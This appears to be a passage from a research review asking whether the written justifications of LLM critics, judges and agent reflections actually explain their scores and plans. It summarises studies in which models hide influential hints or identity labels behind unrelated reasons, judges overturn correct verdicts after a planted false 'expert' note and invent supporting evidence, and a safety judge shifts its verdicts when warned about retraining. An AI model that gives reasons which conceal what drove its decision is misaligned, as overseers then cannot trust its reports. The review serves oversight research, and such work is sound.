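In three decisions, the agent moved into a wall even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately. A critic might likewise recognise a wrong bank when asked about it and still give the plan a score of 0.9.

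### Early commitment in other models

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also found early commitment on mathematics, logic and science questions. They kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly made a difference to the answer. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13–23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, whereas in the grid world it rose gradually.

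The researchers then corrupted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the first condition they also deleted the later text, which might have repeated the correct numbers, while in the second they left the earlier text intact. When they corrupted half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so text that had no effect on the answer as written could still change it when altered.

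How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly required recall, a classifier could read the final answer from the model's hidden states near the start, well before another language model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's hidden states and text revealed the answer at about the same rate, while GPT-OSS showed a smaller gap than on the recall questions. On the recall questions, the answer was generally available earlier in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1.

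These reasoning models are all open, so researchers can edit their traces and examine their hidden states, but they are well behind the strongest current systems. If the pattern continues, a stronger critic would settle more of its scores early because it would find more plans easy to judge.

### Effects that bypass the written reasoning

Foutter and colleagues, who study driving models, state a strict condition for full mediation. If someone changes the written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car's planned path must turn right, and the camera image must not override that change by influencing the path directly. This is hard to check directly during training, so they mostly use the weaker test of whether the image, the reasoning and the path are consistent.

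They also added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to images of 66 road scenes. Their own model's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes and its reasoning in 12. Both responded, and the reasoning accounted for the path, in only five scenes. In the other 16 scenes where the path responded, the hazard seems to have affected it without a matching written reason. Conversely, a comparison model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

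Reasoning and answer can also match because both come from the same internal features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* tested the effect of removing features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. In five models with up to 9 billion parameters, removing these shared features from the direct run lowered the answer's probability much more than removing the same number of other features did. But the amount of overlap between the two runs' features hardly predicted the size of this drop, as an above-average overlap made a large drop only 8% more likely. Some important features also never appeared in the written reasoning.

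In a critic, features that represent the bank's name could likewise produce both the score and a sentence about the bank. The sentence would then accurately report what influenced the score without having caused it. The feature test can't establish that reasoning mediates an answer, because it covers only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and its main measurement comes from a run without reasoning.

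"Mediated" can also refer to steps inside the model. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used causal tests on judge models and traced 82% of a bias's effect on verdicts through intermediate computations in the network's layers. This figure doesn't measure how much of the effect passed through written reasoning.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

For some tasks there is a mathematical argument that the reasoning must do the work. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, start from the fact that a language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps before it writes the next token. To take more steps, it has to write something down and read it back. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach. If someone replaces the reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots,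 the model's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling. It follows that:

accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with reasoning − ceiling

The main example is a long series of rearrangements of five objects, with each rearrangement drawn from a set of 60. The model must find the single rearrangement that has the same overall effect. As the series grows, the highest possible accuracy without writing down intermediate results falls to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Small models that had learned to write down the running result solved every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those results.

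He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, where the ceiling is unknown. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing all the reasoning. The model could apparently still find the answer in one of the shuffled sentences, even though they no longer formed an argument. He and colleagues add that their theorems don't require the reasoning to be faithful or even readable.

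Whether a critic needs written reasoning therefore depends on the plan. Comparing two bank names takes few steps, and a model may well do it without writing anything. But if a plan swaps the names of five files 200 times and then deletes one, the critic has to follow the swaps to find out which file the plan deletes. This is essentially He and colleagues' rearrangement problem. If the critic judges such plans correctly however long they get, its written record of the swaps must be contributing to its scores. A large model might have enough layers to follow a short list of swaps without writing them down.

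*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly distinguishes a necessity to think out loud from a mere propensity to do so. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the reasoning on tasks that need it written out as a scratchpad that the model uses, not as its account of how it thinks. A critic could likewise need its list of file swaps to work out the score, even if it never mentioned that an approving comment in the code had also raised the score.

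### Running the tests on a critic

None of these studies edits a critic's reasoning within a search. The closest test on judges, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, removed the explanation by telling the judge to give only its verdict. This changes the judge's instructions as well as its reasoning, so the test can't separate their effects.

An investigator could adapt the tests as follows:

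| Test | Procedure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cut short | Stop the reasoning after each sentence and ask for the score | Note where the text first states a score, since the critic can copy it from there |
| Planted error | Reverse one claim about the plan; record the score at once and again after the critic continues | Choose a claim that ought to change the score, and read the continuation for corrections |
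| Paraphrase | Have a model that can't see the plan reword the reasoning | Check that the meaning is unchanged |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with dots | Use several kinds of filler, because strange text may itself change the score |
| Transplant | Combine one plan with the reasoning about another | Use plans that differ in one respect, and score all four combinations |
| Resampling | Let the critic rewrite its reasoning from a chosen sentence many times | Check whether the removed idea returns later |

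Planted errors are especially hard to use on a critic because it can still see the plan. If it reads "the bank is wrong", it can check the plan and see that the bank is right. An error in an intermediate result, such as which file has which name after 100 swaps, would be harder to correct. The error's position also matters. Jia and Mu found that errors planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors planted three-quarters of the way through.

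The investigator should also rerun the unedited critic several times, since its score may vary even without edits. SPIRAL's critic runs without randomness, so resampling would require turning randomness on, which would make it a slightly different critic. All the tests require access to the actual reasoning. If a developer receives only a summary of a model's private trace, editing the summary can't show how the trace affected the score.

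A developer could instead design the critic so that the plan can affect the score only through the reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a judge that first writes notes on each criterion, quoting evidence, and then scores strictly from those notes. Telling the judge to use only the notes may not be enough if it can still see the original text. But if a separate model call assigns the score from the notes without receiving the plan, the comment "carefully verified" could raise the score only by changing the notes.

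The comment might affect the score without appearing in the notes. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then transplanted this reasoning into prompts that contained no hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. In a critic, the comment could similarly make the notes slightly more favourable throughout, which would raise the score from the second call even though the comment was not in that call's input.

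## Does the justification disclose what moved the score?

In the rent example, the comment "carefully verified" raised the critic's score, but the justification mentioned only the bank. Researchers create such cases deliberately by planting a cue, an irrelevant piece of information, in a model's input. They then check whether the cue changes the decision and whether the model's explanation mentions it. The test suits SPIRAL's justifications because a justification can pass without having influenced the score, as long as it mentions what did.

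On a judge, a language model that evaluates other models' output, the test has four steps:

1. Take two answers to the same question and keep their wording fixed throughout.
2. Attach labels that should not matter, such as "written in 2025" to one answer and "written in 1950" to the other, and ask the judge which answer is better and why.
3. Swap the labels and ask again.
4. If the verdict has changed, check whether the judge's reasons mention the labels.

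Only the labels differ between the two runs, so a change in score beyond the judge's random variation must come from the labels. The investigator doesn't need to know what else the judge responds to.

### Hints in exam questions

The method comes from work on chain of thought. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) biased models towards particular answers, for example by suggesting one in the prompt. The models defended the biased answers in their written reasoning without mentioning the bias. Chen, Benton and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025) planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

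Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and another was that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Newer models acknowledged hints more often than older ones from the same developer. These rates are not comparable with those from 2025. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases this time, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

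The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledgment. For the professor's hint, the rate was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 97.3% when any text matching a phrase such as "the professor believes" counted. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't indicate that the professor's opinion had determined their answer.

In a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that the models suppress in their answers what they recognise in their reasoning. Part of the gap may exist because the prompt told the models to select an answer and didn't ask them to explain it. Either way, a developer who kept only a reasoning critic's final output might lose most of what its trace disclosed.

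### Judges that leave out the labels

An LLM judge does nearly the same job as a planning critic, because it reads another model's output, gives a verdict and writes a reason. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt asked for the number of the better response and then "a brief explanation of why this response is better". It also included, after the two responses, sentences about when each was written or who wrote it.

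On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. It also chose the first answer more often when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the other as coming from an unknown source (62%, against 44% with those labels swapped). Swapping the dates shifted Gemini's choices by 16 points on the factual questions and 4 on the stories. No justification from either model mentioned a label. The judges wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

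Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are the results for dates and education on the short stories. Each shift is the difference in how often the judge chose the first story when the labels were swapped:

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Reasons naming the date | Shift towards "educated" | Reasons naming education |
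|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% | 19 points | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% | 35 points | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 points | 5% | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% | 46 points | 5.5% |

The smallest of these shifts are weak evidence. Gender labels had no consistent effect, yet they produced differences of up to 6 points, so chance could account for much of an 8-point shift. GPT-4o's date shifts are identical in the two papers, so the later paper does not independently confirm them.

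On factual questions, two of the judges mentioned the date more often, Gemma in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, but the date still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, it shifted their verdicts almost as much, and they hardly ever mentioned it. A developer who measured how often a critic disclosed such an influence on one kind of task therefore couldn't assume the same rate on another.

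Labels can be relevant, which makes some of the shifts more reasonable. A factual answer from 2025 is more likely to be up to date than one from 1950, and an expert is more likely to be right. But if the judge preferred an answer because it was recent, omitting that reason still makes the justification unfaithful.

### What the averages hide

The acknowledgment rates cover all of a judge's reasons, including those for verdicts that the labels did not change. In those cases the judge has no effect of the labels to disclose, so a low average might seem unfair. A simple count shows when this matters.

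Each judge saw every pair twice, once with each arrangement of the labels, giving 200 verdicts per test. When swapping the labels reverses a verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts differs from the one the judge would have given without labels. A shift of 71 points means that at least 71 of the 100 pairs reversed, and possibly more, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. The date labels therefore changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 200 verdicts on stories. None of its 200 reasons named the date, including those for the changed verdicts, so the result is not an artifact of averaging.

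The education label appeared in 26 of Qwen's 200 reasons (13%). The labels changed at least 74 verdicts, so even if all 26 of those reasons belonged to changed verdicts, at least 48 changed verdicts came with a reason that didn't mention the label.

The same calculation is inconclusive for Gemma on factual questions. Of its 200 written reasons, 92 mentioned the date, and the labels changed at least 37 verdicts. The reasons for those 37 verdicts might all have mentioned the date, or none might have. The published average therefore can't show whether Gemma's reasons mentioned the date whenever it affected the verdict or at random.

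The ethnicity labels suggest that a critic may mention a label whether or not it affected the verdict. On factual questions, Gemma named the supposed author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, but Gemma's verdicts shifted by 0 points and Qwen's by −3. Unless changes in opposite directions cancelled out, the labels had little or no effect. The measure counts any explicit reference to a label, so it could also include remarks that dismissed it. A useful test has to compare how often reasons mention a label when it changed the verdict with how often they mention it when it didn't.

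### Is it fair to expect a mention?

Zaman and Srivastava's defence of incomplete explanations also applies to these judges. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites earlier work that found that models' explanations, like people's, include only some of the causes.

As with the rent plan, leaving out a cause matters more when that cause has a larger effect. If a label changes three verdicts in a hundred, a short justification can reasonably omit it. For Claude 3 Haiku, changing the date reversed the verdict on most pairs of stories, regardless of how their writing differed. A justification that mentions only the writing would lead a reader to predict the wrong verdict when the date labels change.

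Lack of space also doesn't fully explain the omissions. Gemma's and Qwen's brief reasons included ethnicity labels that had little effect. In Chen, Benton and colleagues' study, reasoning that left out an influential hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

A better defence of the judges is that they were asked why the chosen response was better, not what had influenced their verdict. "It is clearer" answers that question, while a date or an author's education would be an odd answer. These experiments show that an ordinary justification does not reliably disclose influences, but they leave open whether the judge could have named the label if asked directly. For a planning critic, the ordinary justification is usually all that users have.

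Both studies also asked for the verdict before the reason. A reason written second can still be accurate, as the referee example showed, so the order doesn't excuse the omission. But judges that reason first might disclose more. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested one such judge in *Context Over Content*. They asked three judges whether responses were safe, and varied a sentence about the consequences, such as a warning that models with low scores would be retrained. In the most affected case, a judge distilled from DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of borderline responses unsafe without the sentence and 23.3% with it. A keyword search of that judge's 4,560 reasoning traces found no mention of the consequences.

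This zero is weaker evidence than it appears. On average, the sentence changed that judge's rate of unsafe verdicts by only two or three points, and on one of the two safety datasets it made more verdicts stricter than more lenient. The keyword list also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". It would be surprising if thousands of discussions of harmful requests contained none of them, so the search may not have worked as intended. Young's results, in which reasoning traces acknowledged most of the influential hints, are a better guide to what such traces can disclose.

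### When the explanation changes but the verdict doesn't

*The Silent Judge* and its successor looked for a label in the reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a paper from May 2026, instead measured how labels change the reasons, even when the verdict stays the same. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
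|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Labels for the source of each summary, a language model or a traditional program |
| Flip | The same labels swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-after | The swapped labels first, then the correct ones, with a chance to revise the verdict |

In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. The summaries differed little in quality, and even the "correct" labels were wrong about one of the two.

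When labels left the verdict unchanged, the judges still rewrote their explanations heavily. The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 is hard to interpret. The paper defines drift as half of one minus the cosine similarity between the two explanations, so a drift of 0.78 would require a similarity of −0.56, which would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The figure may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. Either way, an explanation can be reworded and still give the same reason.

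A more specific measure checked whether an explanation's language was closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. About 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations and 25–35% of Llama 3.1 8B's were closer to the favoured label, compared with 10% or fewer for the other three models. The equivalent in a planning critic would be a score that stays at 0.9 when someone marks a tool as "official", while the justification changes from "names the right bank" to "uses a trustworthy tool". At least one of those justifications would explain the score poorly.

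The paper's ideal judge gives the same verdict and explanation whatever the labels are. This is a good goal for a judge, but it doesn't test whether explanations are faithful. If a label changes the verdict, a faithful explanation must also change to include the label as a cause. The paper describes stability under label changes as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

It is also unclear what the judges were responding to. Without labels, they chose summary 1 between 46% and 55% of the time. With labels and a plain prompt, they chose it 75–100% of the time, and swapping the labels left that range unchanged. If they had simply favoured the summary labelled as a language model's work, the swap should have reversed their preference. When the two summaries were identical, the judges called a tie in at least 97.6% of cases, whatever the labels.

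### Fixing the evidence before the score

*Faithful or Fabricated?* also tests a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which uses the judge mentioned earlier that scores strictly from its own notes. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and the protocol locks them before scoring starts. The judge then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the totals decide the verdict.

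The paper compares this with a plain verdict and with rubric-guided reasoning, in which the prompt lists the same four criteria but nothing is locked. It also tests two further cues by padding one summary with redundant words or rewriting it in a more confident tone. The ranges cover the five judges:

| | Plain verdict | Rubric-guided | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts revised after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
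| Shift towards the wordier summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards the more confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

The rubric made the judges more susceptible to padding and confidence. The paper suggests that criteria such as fluency give the judge a way to reward an assertive tone. A critic with a rubric might give a plan full of reassuring comments credit for "coherence", and then cite coherence in its justification. However, the rubric prompt, as printed, puts the verdict before the explanation, so this result may reveal little about judges that actually reason first.

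Much of the improvement from fixing the evidence first probably comes from ties. Without labels, the evidence-first judges declared a tie in 82–94% of comparisons, while the plain judges never did. A judge that nearly always declares a tie has few preferences to revise. Ties were mostly the right answer, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 ties. But a search needs its critic to separate good plans from bad ones, and frequent ties would leave the choice to the tie-breaking rule. The paper's results for summaries of clearly different quality aren't broken down by protocol, so they don't show how well the evidence-first judge can tell good summaries from bad ones.

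The experiments also cover only summarisation and use small models that are now old, and the paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. The protocol is promising but needs testing on harder decisions with stronger judges.

### Newer judges

A study closer to planning had less encouraging results about asking for evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested judges that read the full record of an agent's work and can use tools to check the result. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. To allow for random variation, they compared the majority of three verdicts with the note to the majority of three without it. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and dataset.

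In one case, an agent had moved a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, then deferred to the supposed expert's note and failed the agent. The two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, stated the right conclusion before siding with the note in 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, respectively. A reader of the full text could catch such cases because the evidence the judge describes doesn't support its verdict, but a reader who saw only a short final reason might miss them. The smaller judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence for the note's verdict, and invented evidence is much harder for a reader to catch.

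Brown and colleagues then required Sonnet 4.6 to work out the task's criteria and cite a specific observation for each one. The rate of harmful reversals fell only from 18% to 16%, perhaps partly because this requirement, unlike the evidence-first protocol, didn't lock the evidence before scoring. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the rate to 5%, though the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of cue to expect. The warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

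Newer models have lost some of the older judges' biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They subtracted the rate at which each judge changes its verdict when it receives the same prompt again, which was 9.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5 in one of the two datasets.

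After this correction, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6% of the newer judges' verdicts, compared with 37% and 21% for the two older ones. The effects of emotional tone and invented citations had not weakened. The newer judges often marked an answer down for its citation, whereas earlier work had found that judges trust citations. Marking these answers down may be sensible, since the citations were fake.

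So irrelevant cues still influence judges' verdicts. The judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study also wrote short explanations, but the study did not measure whether the explanations mentioned the cues, and Brown and colleagues did not calculate how often their judges acknowledged the note. The near-zero acknowledgment rates come from models released between 2024 and 2025, and current judges could acknowledge cues more or less often.

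### The same test on a planning critic

No published study appears to have run a planted-cue test on a tree-search agent's critic and checked both its scores and its justifications. Brown and colleagues' judges evaluated finished work, not partial plans. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that search for documents, and its comparisons suggest that the order of the first evidence affects their final answers more when they search than when they receive all the evidence at once. This is a reason to expect order effects in agents that explore, but the study did not examine a critic's justifications.

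The test would be easy to run on SPIRAL. In the migraine example, the investigator could add the comment "recommended tool" next to the unnecessary call to attend the meeting. Suppose the critic's score for this step then rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and its justification reads "the plan makes steady progress". The comment would have tripled the score without appearing in the justification. It could also change the path, because in the earlier replay any score above 0.8 for attending put the unnecessary call into the plan.

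One example proves little, so the investigator would need many partial plans, each scored with the misleading label and with a neutral one of similar length, such as "available tool". The neutral label shows how much the score changes when any comment appears. Suppose that the test covers 200 plans and gives these results (all the numbers are invented):

| Effect of the misleading label | Plans | Justifications that name it |
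|---|---|---|
| Raised the score | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Did not change the score | 140 | 21 (15%) |

The overall rate is 16.5%, but comparing the rows is more useful. This critic names the label in 20% of the cases where it mattered, and almost as often where it didn't. A user could therefore learn very little about the label's effect from whether a justification mentions it.

The label's position may affect the result. Brown and colleagues found that their note had about half as much effect in the middle of the agent's record as in the judge's instructions, so a comment inside a plan may be a relatively weak cue. Whether the label is helpful or misleading may matter too. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An investigator who planted only misleading labels might overestimate how often the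 critic discloses helpful ones.

SPIRAL's critic reads one plan at a time, so testing whether the order of candidates affects their scores requires a different critic. *Agent Alpha* (2026) describes a tree-search agent for operating computers whose evaluator scores all the actions that branch from the same node together. An investigator could reverse the list and see whether each action keeps its score. If actions always score higher when listed first, a justification that mentions only the first action's merits omits the effect of its position.

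In some planners, a changed verdict would immediately affect what the agent does. The critic in *SPIN* (2026), a planning system for industrial tasks, reports whether the task is accomplished, then whether the agent can answer now, and then gives a short rationale. A positive verdict can end the run early. If a planted label such as "final result" caused that verdict, the agent might stop before finishing the task, and the user would have to rely mainly on the rationale to learn why.

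These tests all require the investigator to guess which cues matter. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the guessing. A language model proposes features that might influence a decision, the system varies each one in the input, and statistical tests identify those that change decisions without appearing in the written reasoning. Across three decision tasks and seven models, the method rediscovered known gender and race biases in hiring and found new ones, including an effect of writing formality. The same procedure, applied to plans a critic has already scored, could find comments or tool names that influence the scores but that nobody had thought to test.

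After the critic gives its score and justification, the investigator should also ask which parts of the input raised or lowered the score, a question the judge studies left out. If the critic then names the label when it affected the score and not when it made no difference, the original omission came mostly from how the prompt asked for a reason, and a developer could fix it by changing the prompt. If the critic still doesn't name a label that affected the score, asking for longer or more careful justifications is unlikely to help.

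## Critiques and reflections that the planner reads

SPIRAL's justifications can't change its plans because no later step takes them as input. PANEL, SWE-Search and Reflexion put similar text into the planner's input, where it can change what the agent does next, whether or not it accurately explains a score.

Suppose the planner in the rent example reads the critique "the plan names the wrong bank" and then proposes a transfer to a different bank. It would be natural to conclude that the critic found a mistake and the planner fixed it. But the planner might have changed its proposal after reading any critique at all, or it might have followed a critique that was false. Each possibility needs its own check:

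| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Having a critique makes a difference | Delete the critique and rerun the planner |
| The content of the critique makes a difference | Swap in a critique of some other plan and rerun the planner |
| The critique is true | Compare it with the plan and the landlord's details |

### How PANEL chooses a step

In PANEL, the model picks each step of a solution from five candidates after reading its own critiques of them. It adds the chosen step to the solution and repeats the process until it reaches an answer.

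Li and colleagues compared this with the same kind of step-by-step search without critiques. They used 45 competition mathematics problems (AIME) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

| Model | Questions | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AIME | 17.8% | 24.4% |
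| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA Diamond | 51.5% | 54.5% |

The biggest gain, on AIME, is three problems, and the gains on the science questions are 11 and 6. So the critiques probably helped these old models a little.

The critiques also changed many of the choices. With the 8B model on AIME, 62.2% of choices at the first step differed from those made without critiques, compared with 31.1% at the second and 6.7% at the third. Li and colleagues conclude that critiques matter mostly early on. But these percentages match 28, 14 and 3 out of all 45 problems, so part of the decline may come from solutions that had already ended. If the call that makes the choice involves any randomness, some choices would also differ between two runs without critiques.

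Deleting a PANEL critique removes the verdict as well as the explanation. Since the critic writes an explanation only for steps it marks "incorrect", the planner could get the critique's whole benefit by avoiding those steps and ignoring the reasons. Keeping the verdicts and deleting the explanations would settle whether the explanations help, but Li and colleagues didn't run that test.

When the 8B model was given critiques written by the 70B model, which were presumably more accurate, its score on the science questions fell from 38.9% to 32.3%, slightly below the search with no critiques. When it chose among complete solutions instead of single steps, the larger model's critiques raised its score from 32.5% to 35.4%. A better critic therefore doesn't guarantee better choices by the planner that reads its critiques.

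### How SWE-Search returns feedback to the planner

In SWE-Search, the planner reads the critic's explanation of an action only if the search returns to that action's parent node. Numbers alone determine whether it returns, because Antoniades and colleagues kept language models out of the selection step, partly to make the search easier to interpret. The system allows at most three expansions per node and 100 iterations in total, so some explanations will go unread.

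Text can also influence the outcome at the end, when several model calls debate up to five finished solutions. If the search had found a correct solution, the debate selected one 84% of the time, compared with 73% when the system relied on the critic's values.

On 300 real software faults, SWE-Search raised the share of faults fixed from 25.7% to 31.0% with GPT-4o and from 18.0% to 24.7% with Qwen2.5 72B. The full system adds search, feedback and debate together, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Antoniades and colleagues report that the feedback loop was often responsible when the full system fixed a fault that the simpler agent could not. They also observed that the planner repeated itself without feedback, but this is weaker evidence that the feedback's content matters, because almost any new text in the input could make an exact repeat less likely.

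In the earlier case where the planner declared a job done too soon, the critic did not know the repair was faulty. Its comment about missing tests was a guess, and it was useful because the planner could check it by running code.

The critic could also misjudge good actions. In one case, the planner searched for the right file and found it, but the critic didn't recognise this and gave the action a low value. Antoniades and colleagues fixed the problem by writing separate critic prompts for searching, planning and editing. Without that fix, a planner that followed the critic's comments might have abandoned a good step.

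### How Reflexion stores lessons

A Reflexion agent reads its stored reflections before each new attempt at a task. The model that writes a new reflection also receives the earlier ones and the record of the failed attempt. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent kept only its last three reflections and completed 130 of 134 tasks.

Shinn and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, one version of the agent could reread its last attempt, and another also had a reflection on that attempt. The reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Both versions could reread the attempt itself, so the reflection must have contributed something more than access to it.

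The other ablation used 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust:

| Agent runs its own tests | Agent writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Each 8-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern is plausible. Reflections helped when the agent had test results and did harm when it had none. Shinn and colleagues explain that without tests the agent couldn't tell whether its program worked, so it made harmful edits to correct programs.

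Reflections didn't always help. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues ended the runs after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving, and they describe its reflections as unhelpful.

### Replacing the lessons with nonsense

These ablations leave out the text altogether. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) keeps the text but changes its content. It tests four frameworks that let agents learn from stored experience (ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory), using 13 models and nine benchmarks.

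The frameworks store experience in two forms. Trajectories are records of earlier attempts, with their actions and results. Summaries are general lessons that a model has drawn from such records, much like reflections, though they often come from other tasks. Zhao and colleagues altered them as follows:

| Change | Trajectories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the heading, delete the content | The same |
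| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Damage key words |
| Irrelevant | Substitute attempts at unrelated tasks | Substitute unrelated statements, such as a remark about art |
| Filler | Not used | Substitute strings of symbols |

On one definition, an agent is faithful to its experience if changing the experience changes its behaviour. This tests influence rather than accuracy, so an agent that followed a false lesson would pass.

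Changing the trajectories often lowered performance sharply. With G-Memory and the model Qwen3-235B, agents completed 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks. Replacing one set of trajectories with irrelevant ones cut this to 47.8%, while replacing the summaries with symbols cut it only to 77.6%, one task fewer. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the agents' own trajectories lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%, and changing the summaries again had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ExpeL, scored 53 on HotPotQA with its original summaries and between 47 and 56 with altered ones.

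ReasoningBank stores only summaries, so its agents had no trajectories to rely on instead. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the summaries lowered success on all four groups of website tasks. But corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols, made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. The agent apparently benefited from having a block of text in its input, whatever it said.

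The "corrupt" condition is a weaker test than its name suggests. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, markers replace a few words but most of the advice is legible, so an agent could still have used it. The irrelevant and filler conditions don't have this problem.

### Why the summaries had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that many summaries are vague or don't fit the current task. They looked at website tasks on which an agent succeeded without summaries and failed with them, and sorted the failures by cause. These are the results for online shopping:

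| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson distracted the agent from its goal | 45.2% | 79.2% |
| The agent relied on a wrong assumption in the lesson | 32.3% | 8.3% |
| The agent drew a conclusion too early | 22.6% | 12.5% |

They also suggest that models rely more on the text of the current attempt than on stored lessons. To estimate the influence of each part of the input, they measured how sensitive the output was to small changes in the model's internal representation of that part. Summaries had consistently low influence, and the current attempt dominated in the later layers. But they measured this just before the agent's final action. A lesson that determined where the agent went at the start could have little direct influence by then, because its effects would already be part of the current attempt.

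Their remaining explanation is that some tasks don't require any stored experience. They gave Qwen3-32B, running in ExpeL, 100 questions from each of two collections that require combining several facts, and counted exact matches with the right answer:

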